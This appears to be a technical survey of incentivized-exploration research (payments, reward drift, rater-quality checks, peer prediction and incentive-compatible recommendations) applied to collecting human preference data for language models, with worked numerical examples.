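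The worst cases are problems that Frazier and colleagues call *diamonds in the rough*. Suppose the choice is between a safe option that gives 1 per round and an endless supply of untried options. One in 10,000 of the untried options gives 200 in every round, and the rest give nothing. An untried option is worth 0.02 on average, so the principal must pay 0.98 for each trial. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, staying with the safe option is worth 100 in total, while searching until a diamond turns up is worth 198. But the principal pays 97 for the search, which is nearly all of the 98 gained.

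Unusual responses from a language model may be similar, with many failures for each success. If the developer could screen out most of the failures, so that one in 1,000 of the remaining options was a diamond, the search would be worth about 1,820 and cost only 73 in payments. Improving the candidates can therefore help much more than increasing the budget.

In less extreme problems, payments may achieve far more than the theorem guarantees. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou point out in *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms* that the bound has to hold for any distribution of rewards, and that a principal who knows more about the uncertainty could do better. They also note that the theorem assumes customers see the full history, so it doesn't cover a platform that influences customers by controlling what they know.

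### People who value money differently

Frazier and colleagues assume that money is worth the same to everyone. Han and colleagues give each agent a *conversion ratio* $r$, which is how much reward one unit of money is worth to that agent. The necessary payment is then

$$c=\frac{x-y}{r}$$

In the running example with $f$ at 0.65, the gap is 0.15. An agent with $r=2$ will try the novel option for a payment of 0.075, but one with $r=0.5$ needs 0.30.

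If one trial is enough, it can be worth waiting for a cheaper user. Suppose half of users have each of the two ratios and the developer can tell them apart. When an expensive user arrives, waiting for a cheap one delays the trial by two users on average. Each of those users would have gained about 0.061 from the result, so the delay loses users about 0.12 in total but saves 0.225 in payment. Han and colleagues prove that when the principal knows every agent's ratio, the cheapest way to get any given rate of exploration is to pay only agents whose ratio is above some threshold.

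A real developer would have only clues to each agent's ratio, such as a user's past purchases. Han and colleagues therefore have the principal see a signal that may be more or less informative about that ratio. She can then guarantee a fraction $1-p^*\gamma$ of OPT after subtracting payments, where $p^*$ is the lowest rate of unpaid choices that still covers the payments. They prove that a less informative signal never improves this guarantee.

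If everyone has the same ratio, $p^*$ is $\lambda/(r+\lambda)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the guarantee is 80% when $r$ is 2 and about 50% when $r$ is 0.5. So whether a payment programme is worthwhile can depend on how much people care about the money, which a developer would have to measure.

These models also assume that a large enough payment settles the choice. In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021), a payment only makes a choice more likely. If a share $s$ of users would choose an option unpaid, then with a payment the share becomes

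$$\hat{s}=\frac{s+G}{1+G}$$

where $G$ increases with the size of the payment. If 10% of users would choose the unusual option anyway and $G$ is 0.5, 40% choose it when the developer pays. A quarter of the payments then go to people who needed no persuading, so each additional trial costs a third more than the advertised price.

### Paying for results instead of choices

Han and colleagues prove that payments based only on the reward can fail completely, however large they are. A developer might prefer to pay for good outcomes in this way, for example with a bonus to annotators whose prompts lead to responses that users love.

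A simplified version of their proof has two familiar options, which succeed 11% and 9% of the time, and many novel options, of which 10% always succeed and 90% never do. A novel option that works would be very valuable to the principal, because everyone could use it from then on. But the first person to try a novel option has a 10% chance of success, which is between the chances of the two familiar options.

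The principal sees only success or failure, so she can set one payment for each. The 11% option is best for the agent if success is worth more than failure after adding the payments, and the 9% option is best if failure is worth more. If they are worth the same, the agent is indifferent between all the options. So no pair of payments makes the novel option strictly the best choice.

Han and colleagues give the example of a funding agency that can't tell whether a scientist got a result by following an ambitious plan or by stumbling on it. A developer that rewards annotators for good results has the same problem if it doesn't know what they attempted. This is less of a problem on a platform that records which model or feature a user selected, because the developer can pay for the selection itself.

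### When one trial isn't enough

The running example assumes that one trial reveals an option's value. *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) studies random rewards. Its agents have no prior beliefs and prefer the option with the highest average reward so far. When the principal wants an agent to choose a different option, she pays the agent the difference between the two options' averages.

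In this setting, the total payment and the regret can differ. Wang and Huang describe two arms with true average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. By bad luck, their averages after twenty observations are reversed. An agent who pulls the worse arm needs no payment but adds 0.8 to the regret. Getting the agent to pull the better arm adds no regret but costs 0.8 in payment. A payment may therefore compensate the agent for a loss that it expects only because its estimates are wrong.

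Wang and Huang show that three payment policies hold both regret and total payment to the order of $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of agents. One uses the upper-confidence-bound rule to choose the target arm. Under that rule, the target's average can trail the best average by no more than the target's own margin for uncertainty, $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$ after $n$ trials by round $t$. The payment can't exceed that margin either, so it tends to shrink as evidence about the arm accumulates. Over all rounds, the expected total is at most

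$$\sum_{i\ge 2}\frac{16\log T}{\Delta_i}+\frac{2N\pi^2}{3}$$

where $N$ is the number of arms, arm 1 is the best, and $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$'s true average falls short of it. With two arms that differ by 0.1, the bound is about 1,490 for 10,000 agents and 2,220 for a million. The maximum cost per agent falls from about 0.15 to 0.002.

A better policy could reduce these totals but not change how they grow. Wang and Huang prove that any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ must pay an amount of order $\log T$ for some sets of arms.

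They also simulated nine arms with average rewards from 0.1 to 0.9, using 10,000 agents and averaging over 1,000 runs. A modified form of Thompson sampling had the lowest regret and the lowest payments. It alternates between letting one agent take the arm with the best average and paying the next, if necessary, to take the arm with the highest random draw. Another policy explored at random but less and less often, and the settings that required lower payments produced more regret.

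All three policies begin by getting agents to try every arm once. That is easy with nine arms but impossible if every text a language model could write is a separate arm.

### Infinitely many options

Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, extended the theory to infinitely many options by assuming that similar options have similar rewards. If $\Phi(a,a')$ is the distance between two options, their average rewards can differ by at most $L\cdot\Phi(a,a')$ for some constant $L$. The principal divides the space of options into small regions, picks a representative from each, and pays agents to explore the representatives by the upper-confidence-bound rule. Regret and total payment are then both at most of the order of

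$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is roughly the number of dimensions needed to describe the options. The result holds even if payments inflate the rewards that agents report, within limits.

The benefit of having more users depends heavily on the number of dimensions, $d$. With a hundred times as many users, the bound on payment per user falls by 78% if $d$ is 1, by 32% if $d$ is 10, and by only 4% if $d$ is 100. A developer could perhaps describe stories by a handful of features, such as genre, tone and structure. If it needed a hundred features, adding users would hardly lower the bound.

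How finely the developer divides the options also matters. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated 20,000 rounds with one-dimensional options and compared three divisions.

| Number of representatives | Regret | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,774 | 52 |
| 17 (their recommended spacing) | 223 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 6,663 | 3,822 |

Three representatives are too few because none is close to the best option. If there are 100,000, they outnumber the rounds five to one, so the principal keeps paying for first trials. For stories, a single option covering all unusual ones would probably be too coarse, and a separate option for every exact wording would be far too fine.

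The assumption that similar options have similar rewards suits some kinds of text better than others. Two versions of a story that differ in one word are usually about equally good, but one wrong character can break a program. The developer would need a measure of distance between responses that accounts for how they function as well as for differences in their text.

No method can do better on the hardest problems of this kind, even without incentives. When the good options are close together, methods that divide the space more finely around promising options can reduce regret. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether such methods would also keep payments low.

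### When payment is unnecessary

*Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) studies how far differences in taste can replace payment. In its model, agents give different weights to an option's attributes. The principal knows how tastes are distributed but not any particular agent's tastes. She pays only for options that few people have tried and that the next agent would be unlikely to choose without payment.

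If at least a fraction $p$ of agents truly prefers each option, the expected total payment is at most of the order of $N^2e^{2/p}$, where $N$ is the number of options, and this bound doesn't grow with the number of agents. Payments help at the start, and after that people who like each option keep supplying evidence about it. When agents fall into a limited number of types, regret also stays below a fixed limit, however many agents arrive.

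But the limit can be enormous. The factor $e^{2/p}$ is 55 when half of agents prefer each option, and nearly 500 million when a tenth prefer each. Chen and colleagues can replace it with a much smaller one if the principal knows $p$ or if there is a limited number of types. The result also requires every option to be some agent's favourite. In the running example everyone has the same tastes, so nobody prefers the worse option and the guarantee doesn't apply. For the same reason, the result doesn't ensure cheap exploration of a large set of unusual responses if many of them are bad.

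Agrawal and Tulabandhula (2020), in *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments*, dropped the assumption that users differ and used payments to imitate those differences. Their platform adds a random bonus or penalty to each option, which makes the user behave like someone with slightly different tastes. After an initial stage of forced exploration, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of users, and total payments are bounded similarly. With 8 options and a million users, their formula for total payments gives about 45,000, or 0.045 per user, up to a constant factor.

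They also show why a fixed budget can fail when nothing limits which users arrive. If overcoming each later user's preference would cost more than the whole budget, the payments won't change what any of those users choose.

Agrawal and Tulabandhula then compared several payment schemes with a platform that paid nothing and let users choose greedily. In a simulation with 8 options and 800 users, the unpaid platform did well, but other methods consistently did better. The best was a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule, which required large payments. In a second test, based on a public dataset of brain recordings, the unpaid platform outperformed the payment schemes.

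This second result shows that payment can be unnecessary on realistic data, but it isn't evidence about how people behave, because the users and their choices were simulated. The recordings supplied 14 measurements for each user, and the two options were the two possible labels for a recording. With only two options and varied users, greedy choices may well have produced plenty of evidence about both. It would be harder to get evidence about a rare kind of response that hardly anyone would choose unpaid.

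Many annotators don't need to be paid to explore, because the developer already shows them both responses. A bonus for preferring the unusual response would produce false labels, from which the developer would learn nothing. Payment is also unnecessary if a few enthusiasts already try new options and report what they find, or if the developer can assign the options itself.

### What a developer must estimate

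A developer can calculate the payment from the gap between two options alone, but needs more information to decide whether a trial is worth paying for.

- The gap has to be the one users perceive, including any familiarity bias. The developer can measure it directly in money by offering randomly chosen bonuses and finding the amount at which half of users pick the untried option.
- The same experiment would show how much users differ in their response to money, and how many would try the option for nothing. Without that second figure, the developer can't tell what an additional trial costs.
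- The untried option's range of possible values matters as well as its average. If the novel option in the running example could be worth only 0.4 to 0.6, its average would still be 0.5. But once the familiar option had turned out to be worth 0.65, no trial could be worth paying for.
- The developer needs to know how many trials will give a reliable answer. Suppose each trial simply succeeds or fails, and the familiar option is known to succeed 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a novel option succeeds 75% of the time, the developer would need about 170 trials. At 0.15 each they would cost about 25, and it would take more than 400 later users to recover that, compared with three in the original example.
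- The number of later users should include only those who will face a similar choice before the model changes. A result about one version of a model may say little about the next.

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) studies a principal who, like most developers, sees agents' choices but not their rewards, and must use those choices to learn how much to pay. The analysis divides her loss into overpayment and the loss from agents choosing the wrong option. She uses some rounds to test different payments and others to apply what she has learned, so finding the right payment is itself a bandit problem.

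Estimates based on one-time visitors may also be wrong for annotators who come back every day. Han and colleagues warn that a returning agent might choose an option to help or hinder the principal's learning, and so affect future payments. For instance, an annotator who gets bonuses for unfamiliar tasks has a reason to avoid them when no bonus is offered. The developer would then overestimate the annotator's preference for familiar tasks and pay too much to offset it.

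## Keeping payment from distorting the labels

A bonus can persuade a rater to try an unfamiliar response, but it can also change what they report about it. A label is useful to the developer only if it reflects the rater's own judgement. So the developer has to decide exactly what to pay for and how to check that the rater did it.

### How a bonus gets into the rating

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, added this problem to the bandit model. They cite research in which customers gave higher ratings after receiving a discount or coupon. In their model, someone who gets a payment $x$ for trying an option reports

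$$\text{recorded reward}=r_t+f_t(x)$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward and $f_t(x)$ is the distortion, or *reward drift*. The drift is zero when there is no payment, never falls as the payment rises, and grows at most $l$ times as fast as the payment. The principal and the other agents see only the sum.

Suppose a familiar response is worth 0.60 and a novel one 0.57. The developer pays a bonus of 0.10 to anyone who tries the novel response, and half of that bonus, 0.05, gets added to its rating. The novel response is then recorded at 0.62 and ranks above the familiar one. Collecting more ratings at the same bonus doesn't help, because their average settles at 0.62. In general, a fixed bonus can push a worse response above the familiar one whenever the difference in their true values is smaller than the amount the bonus adds to the rating.

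If the developer stopped the bonus after 100 ratings, people would keep choosing the novel response for a while, because its past ratings make it look better. Without the bonus, they would rate it 0.57, and after 67 such ratings its average would drop below 0.60. But preference training usually works from a fixed batch of comparisons, so those corrective ratings may never be collected.

### Why the distortion can fade

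As in Wang and Huang's scheme, Liu and colleagues' principal pays only the difference between the two recorded averages. With an accurate record of both responses, the developer would pay 0.03 instead of 0.10. The leak would be 0.015, and the novel response would be recorded at 0.585, still below the other response.

Later unpaid ratings also correct the effect of early overpayments. Suppose the novel response starts with a recorded value of zero, so the first person gets 0.60 to try it and reports 0.87. It now looks best, so people choose it without payment and each report 0.57. The tenth unpaid rating brings the average below 0.60.

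The general proof for the upper-confidence-bound rule works in a similar way. As before, the payment can't exceed the option's margin for uncertainty. The leak in each rating is at most $l$ times the payment, and after $n$ ratings by round $t$ the average leak is at most

$$2l\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}$$

This shrinks at the same rate as ordinary sampling error, so drift acts like a wider margin of error. The main term in the limit on regret becomes

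$$\sum_{i\ge2}\frac{8(l+1)^2\log T}{\Delta_i}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is again option $i$'s shortfall. Total payment still grows with $\log T$, as it did without drift.

A loss that grows logarithmically can still be large. In the example, with $l$ at 0.5 and a million users, the main term is about 8,300, compared with a loss of 30,000 if everyone used the novel response. With 100,000 users, the main term is 6,900, which is more than the 3,000 they could possibly lose, so the guarantee is uninformative at that size.

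The method did better than its bound in simulations with nine options over 20,000 rounds. Choosing greedily, without exploration, gave a regret of nearly 6,000. As $l$ rose from 0 to 1.1, regret rose from about 350 to 850 under the upper-confidence-bound rule, and from 25 to 75 under Thompson sampling.

The result depends on several assumptions. The payment must track the recorded gap, which a flat bonus for novelty doesn't do. The distortion must end as soon as the payment does, so the model doesn't account for lasting gratitude, or for resentment when a bonus ends. People must also rate the same few options many times, and the options' true values must stay fixed.

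*Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) relaxes the last assumption, which matters to a developer that keeps updating its model. The principal gives old ratings less weight, ignores them after a while, or periodically starts again. Up to logarithmic factors, regret then grows as $\sqrt{T}$ when values change abruptly and as $T^{2/3}$ when they change gradually. Both rates are slower than $T$ but much faster than $\log T$.

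In one simulation, two options worth 0.99 and 0.01 swapped values halfway through 5,000 rounds. Using only recent ratings cut regret from 275 to 135 and raised payments from 42 to 53.

Discounting old ratings also leaves fewer ratings over which to average out the leak. In Chakraborty and Chen's proof for the discounted version, the bound on the average leak doesn't shrink with more trials, so the argument appears to work only if the leak is small compared with the gap between the options. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, their later paper with other colleagues, covers infinitely many options and keeps the same additive form of drift.

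The size of the leak among raters of AI output is an open question, but a developer could measure it by giving a surprise bonus to a random half of the people who have already chosen a novel response, then comparing the two halves' ratings. Announcing the bonus beforehand would spoil the comparison by attracting people who like novelty less. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a leak of 0.05 would take about 560 people in each half.

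### What to pay for

| Payment for | What earns the money | Does it leave the verdict free? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the novel response | Marking it as the better one | No |
| Reading and trying it | Using it in some way that the developer can check, whatever the rater then prefers | Yes, though the payment may still leak into the rating |
| Judging it carefully | Passing a check on attention | Only if the check doesn't depend on the rater's taste |

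Paying for the verdict, with a bonus for choosing the unusual response, can offset a familiarity bias, but it distorts the labels of raters who don't have the bias. If the bias is worth 0.285 on the reward scale, a bonus worth the same to the rater would exactly cancel it. With that bonus, raters without the bias would pick the unusual one of two equally good responses 57% of the time. The developer would also need to know the size of the bias to set the bonus, and could then adjust the labels without paying anyone.

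Paying raters to try unfamiliar responses is safer. The developer might pay a rater to run an unfamiliar program, cook from an unfamiliar recipe or follow an unusual story plan for five turns, and then ask what she thinks. The payment has to cover her time plus the gap in value she perceives between the unfamiliar response and the one she would have chosen. She could collect it without reading the response, so the developer needs some evidence of use, such as the program's output.

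This arrangement doesn't rule out drift, because the customers with coupons were also free to give any rating they liked. A simple precaution is to pay raters the same amount for trying each of the two responses. If payment adds 0.05 to both ratings, they become 0.65 and 0.62, and the familiar response keeps its lead of 0.03. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference, so the added amounts cancel out. But every rater has to try both responses, which may double the work.

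### Checking care

Paying for careful judgement is harder, because the developer can't see how carefully someone reads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. They compare two ways to estimate $\eta$: have an expert label some of the same pairs, or show the rater some pairs twice.

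If a careful rater prefers a certain response with probability $p$ and the expert prefers it with probability $p_e$, the chance that they agree is

$$P(\text{agree with expert})=\tfrac12+2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$$

When the rater sees the same pair twice, the chance that her two answers match is

$$P(\text{agree with self})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ allows for some inconsistency even when she is careful.

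The formulas can be used to calculate how a rater who favours unusual responses would fare. The example assumes pairs with one conventional and one unusual response, an expert who prefers the conventional one in 90% of pairs, and $\delta$ = 0.1. The last row adds a rater the model leaves out, who always picks the response that looks familiar.

| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with herself |
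|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers the conventional response in 90% of pairs | 82% | 95% |
| Careful, prefers it in 30% of pairs | 34% | 95% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the familiar-looking response | 90% | 100% |

If raters earn a bonus for agreeing with the expert, a careful rater who disagrees on these pairs earns less than one who chooses at random. The careful rater could earn more by judging less carefully, and more still by always choosing the conventional response.

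The penalty can matter even when few of the checked pairs involve novelty. Suppose 10 of 100 checked pairs are of this kind, both careful raters agree with the expert 82% of the time on the rest, and the bonus requires 75 agreements. The conventional rater would miss the bonus about 3% of the time, and the dissenter about 25%.

Checking raters against an expert also takes many labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three of four preference datasets, telling careful raters from careless ones takes between 100 and 500 checked labels per person, even with an ideal test that uses the true preference probabilities. Many pairs in these datasets are so close that even a careful rater's choices look nearly random.

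A self-consistency score doesn't depend on whether a rater shares anyone's taste, but she may repeat her first answer only because she remembers it. She can also get a perfect score by following a lazy rule, such as picking the more familiar or the longer response. Swapping the order of the responses catches a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who always picks the more familiar response.

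Careful people may also be less consistent than the method needs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found in an experiment that people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If they were all judging carefully, $\delta$ was 0.64. At that value, the developer would need about twelve times as many repeated pairs as with $\delta$ at 0.1 to estimate, equally well, the attention of a rater who is careful 80% of the time.

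Once the developer can measure a rater's care, it has to decide how pay will depend on that measure. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with the score. When there are many checks and a pass mark, a rater can reduce her effort until she is only just likely to pass. The developer's loss compared with seeing her effort directly then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checks. With steadily rising pay, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the paper proves that no contract can achieve a faster rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces the loss to about 44% of its former size with a pass mark and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

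These results assume that the developer knows how much the rater values money and how burdensome she finds careful work. The paper supports its monitoring methods with calculations on real preference data but reports no trial in which raters worked under the contracts.

### Questions with known answers

A cheaper check is to mix in *golden questions*, which have answers the developer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these should have clear answers and look like the other questions. To find them, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those with a predicted preference furthest from 50%. On most of the six human preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions. Experts can then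 remove unsuitable questions, and raters who do well on the rest get a bonus.

The researchers tested the questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They compared golden questions with standard attention checks, which tell the reader which option to select. For each type, they separated people who got every check right from those who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining pairs. The difference was larger with golden questions, presumably because the standard checks are easy to spot.

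Golden questions were better at identifying accurate raters, but the experiment doesn't show that paying for correct answers made anyone more careful. Measuring accuracy on the remaining pairs also requires a reference answer. A careful rater whose taste differs from the reference can look inaccurate on both sets of questions.

Golden questions may penalise raters who prefer unusual responses, depending on why the answers are considered certain. If one response contains an obvious falsehood, a careful rater should reject it whatever her taste. But a reward model can also assign high confidence to an answer because most past raters preferred the conventional style. A golden question based on that answer would penalise raters for disagreeing with the majority's taste.

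Selecting golden questions by the reward model's certainty can favour familiar responses, even when every golden answer is the better response. Suppose the better response leads by 2 on the reward scale, and the reward model adds 0.285 for familiarity. The predicted preference for the better response is then 91% if it is the familiar one and 85% if it is the unusual one. A cut-off of 90% keeps the first pair and discards the second, so the familiar response is the right answer more often among golden questions than among ordinary pairs. Raters who are told whether they passed could learn to choose the familiar response.

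The developer can avoid this by choosing golden questions with checkable errors, such as a program that fails or a wrong date, and making the unusual response correct in half of them. A rater who always picks the familiar response, or always picks the unusual one, would then score 50%. The method doesn't extend easily to poems or advice, where an error is harder to define. The developer would have to assume that a rater who is careful about programs is also careful about poems.

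### Paying raters for agreeing with one another

When there are no known answers, the developer can score raters by comparing their answers with each other's, a method called *peer prediction*. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) applies it to preference training, using a principal-agent model in which a rater chooses both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. The model therefore distinguishes a lazy rater from one who reads carefully and then misreports.

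They define three properties that a payment scheme should have. *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility* concerns raters who settle on answers without examining the responses, *$\omega$-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility* concerns honest reporting when others are honest too, and *effort competitiveness* concerns raters' effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three, but they have neither proved this nor tested the scheme with raters.

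Chen, Feng and Yu's *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proves that a related scheme makes honest reporting a rater's best strategy, as long as the others are honest and all raters have noisy impressions of a common ranking. Each rater compares one pair, and the payment also depends on how two other raters judge those responses against a third. If Ana prefers response A to response B, she gains when one of the other raters prefers the third response to B, and loses when the other prefers it to A. Because the raters' impressions reflect a common ranking, Ana's honest preference for A means that the third response is more likely to beat B than to beat A. In tests on data about people's preferences for sushi and musicians, raters still had a stronger incentive to report honestly than to misreport, although the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

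The proof assumes that before reading the responses, a rater has no reason to expect others to prefer one over another. An unusual response can break this assumption. Suppose A is unusual, and Ana knows that 70% of raters would prefer the third response to A, while 40% would prefer it to B. If Ana prefers A, choosing it earns her −0.6 on average on the paper's scale from −2 to 2, while falsely choosing B earns her 0.6.

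Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend the approach to rankings of several responses. A rater gains a point for each pair she orders the same way as another rater and loses a point for each pair they order differently. The paper proves that if the other raters are honest, no ranking gives her a better chance of reaching any given score than an honest one. This helps when raters must reach a minimum score to get more work, because even cautious raters then have nothing to gain by ranking dishonestly. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, had found that no existing scheme naturally gave this guarantee without strong assumptions.

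The ranking scheme also needs responses that are interchangeable in advance and raters who have no shared cue to coordinate on. Shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, as suggested in the 2026 paper, would stop raters from all ranking the first response highest. But if one story has an unusual plot, rephrasing won't hide that, and raters could still coordinate by ranking the conventional plot first.

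### Screening users by their choice of model

Ordinary users write their own prompts, so a developer can't easily slip in golden questions or ask them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

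$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12)$$

The developer estimates $\eta$ from each user's record and drops the labels of the least attentive users. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user choosing at random would pick it in about 25. Requiring at least 31 such picks would let through about 6% of users who choose at random and reject about 2% of fully attentive users.

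Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Dropping the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. In a test where both responses came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Training on users selected by their true attentiveness gave a win rate of 67%.

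The simulated users differed in how carefully they chose, but not in taste. Among real users, a difference in taste is easy to mistake for a difference in care. A careful user might pick the stronger model only 60% of the time because she likes unusual answers and the weaker model gives more of them. With $\mu$ at 0.74, the method would estimate her attentiveness at 0.42, and the cut-off of 31 would reject her more than half the time. Cai and Li acknowledge that the data alone can't separate attentiveness from a different $\mu$, and suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account.

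Screening can therefore add to the bias the developer is trying to remove. Suppose 90% of users pick the unusual one of two equally good responses 43% of the time, and the other 10% pick it 80% of the time. Together they pick it in 46.7% of comparisons. Screening out the second group would lower this rate to 43%, and the remaining labels would look cleaner because the remaining users agree more with each other.

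A developer could reduce this risk by screening users only on prompts with checkable answers and using two models that differ in accuracy but are about equally conventional. It should also check whether the users it rejects choose unusual responses more often than the users it keeps. Cai and Li suggest that developers could eventually award credits or badges for attentive feedback. If those rewards depended on picking the stronger model, users who recognised its style could earn them without reading the answers.

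## Guiding raters by recommendation instead of payment

A developer that hears from many users knows more than any one of them about which options have worked, so it can get them to explore without paying them. *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Cohen and Mansour, 2019) explains the idea with a navigation app. A driver knows that the app may occasionally send her down a road just to find out how busy it is. She follows its directions anyway, because the app has up-to-date information about delays and she doesn't.

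An *incentive-compatible recommendation* is advice that a self-interested agent does best to follow, given what the agent knows. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) gives the standard definition. If the principal recommends option $\sigma$, then for every other option $a$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_\sigma-R_a\mid \sigma,\pi,t]\ge 0$$

where $R$ is an option's reward, $\pi$ is the principal's policy for giving advice, and $t$ is the agent's place in line. The agent also assumes that everyone earlier followed their advice. Because the agent knows the policy, they already allow for the chance that the advice is exploratory.

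### How advice can lead someone to explore

In the running example, the first agent takes the familiar option, and now only the developer learns its value, $f$. The developer has announced that it will recommend the novel option to the second agent whenever $f$ is below 0.6. If the second agent gets this recommendation, it concludes that $f$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The familiar option then averages 0.5, the same as the novel one, so the agent loses nothing by complying. If the developer recommends the familiar option instead, the agent concludes that $f$ is above 0.6 and gladly complies.

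The developer recommends the novel option half the time. In half of those cases, $f$ is below 0.5, and the agent would have tried the novel option even with full information. In the other half, $f$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the agent tries an option it would have refused with full information. This second case has an overall probability of 0.25.

Publishing all past results would undo this, because an agent who saw that the familiar option was worth 0.55 would choose it over one worth 0.5 on average. The advice works because it is the same whether $f$ is 0.45 or 0.55.

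The third agent will accept more exploration, because the developer may have learned something useful from the second. Suppose the developer recommends the novel option to the third agent in two situations: the second agent tried it and it beat the familiar option, or nobody has tried it and $f$ is between 0.6 and a higher threshold $i$. The agent can't tell which situation applies. The highest threshold at which they will still comply makes the expected gain from the one equal to the expected loss from the other:

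$$\int_{0.4}^{0.6}\frac{(1-f)^2}{2}\,\frac{df}{0.4}=\int_{0.6}^{i}(f-0.5)\,\frac{df}{0.4}$$

Both sides equal 0.063 when $i$ is about 0.746. By the fourth agent, the expected gain is large enough to cover every remaining value of $f$.

| Agent | Is the first to try the novel option if $f$ is | Probability | Chance that a better novel option is still untried afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | below 0.6 | 50% | 15% |
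| Third | 0.6 to 0.746 | 37% | 3% |
| Fourth | above 0.746 | 13% | 0% |

When everyone sees all past results, that last figure stays at 26%, and the expected regret for a thousand agents is about 49. With the developer's advice, the expected regret is 0.30, no matter how many agents arrive.

In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) proved that for two options with fixed but unknown values, the best policy is always a *threshold policy*: each successive agent is the first to try the novel option for a higher range of $f$, the familiar option's value. Starting with low values makes sense because an agent loses less by exploring when the familiar option is poor, so the same tolerance for loss allows more trials. Later agents then get better-informed advice and will tolerate more exploration.

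The number of agents who explore stays below a fixed limit, so the average loss per agent compared with dictating their choices shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of agents. If few agents are still to come, the principal stops at a lower threshold, since a trial may lose more than those agents would gain from it. Kremer and colleagues add that a principal with some money should spend all of it on the second agent, who has the least reason to trust that the advice reflects experience.

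These calculations assume that agents know their place in line, which users of an AI model rarely do. If the second, third and fourth agents don't know which of them comes first, the developer can have the first of the three try the novel option whatever $f$ is. That agent loses 0.1 on average, but the other two each gain 0.087, so someone who might be any of the three does best to follow the advice. Kremer and colleagues show that the principal does better the less agents know about their position. If they know nothing about it, the principal can do as well as if it chose for them. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) also assumes that agents are unsure of their arrival time, and calls this assumption mild.

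### Hiding exploration among good advice

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, deal with noisy results by hiding a little exploration among a lot of advice that is good for the agent. This is *hidden exploration*. In Slivkins's simplified version, the principal first lets some agents take the familiar option. After that, with a small probability $\epsilon$, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the recommendation. Otherwise the principal recommends whatever looks best on the evidence collected so far. Agents will comply if

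$$\epsilon<\tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G,0)\big]$$

where $G$ is the novel option's estimated lead over the familiar one, given the principal's data after those first trials. The average on the right measures how much an agent can expect to gain from the principal's knowledge when it favours the novel option.

In the running example, $G$ is $0.5-f$ after the first agent, and the average is 0.0125, so the rule allows exploratory advice to one agent in 240. This is cautious. If the exploratory advice is always to try the novel option, a direct calculation allows it for about one agent in nine. Even then, the second agent explores against their own interest only 8% of the time, compared with 25% under the threshold policy, because hidden exploration happens at random rather than when the agent has least to lose.

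Hidden exploration works with noisy rewards and almost any bandit algorithm. Kremer and colleagues also had a version for noisy rewards, but it fixed the exploration schedule in advance, and its regret grew roughly as $T^{2/3}$ for $T$ agents. Mansour and colleagues adapt the schedule to the results, dropping poor options early, and get roughly $\sqrt{T}$. For a million agents, these rates give regret of 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the constants depend on people's beliefs and can be arbitrarily large.

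The freedom to choose the algorithm could be useful in preference training. For its reward model to score answers correctly, a developer needs to know how people respond to many kinds of answer, including ones they would never rank first. Mansour and colleagues point out that a principal could use their method to study the worst options in detail.

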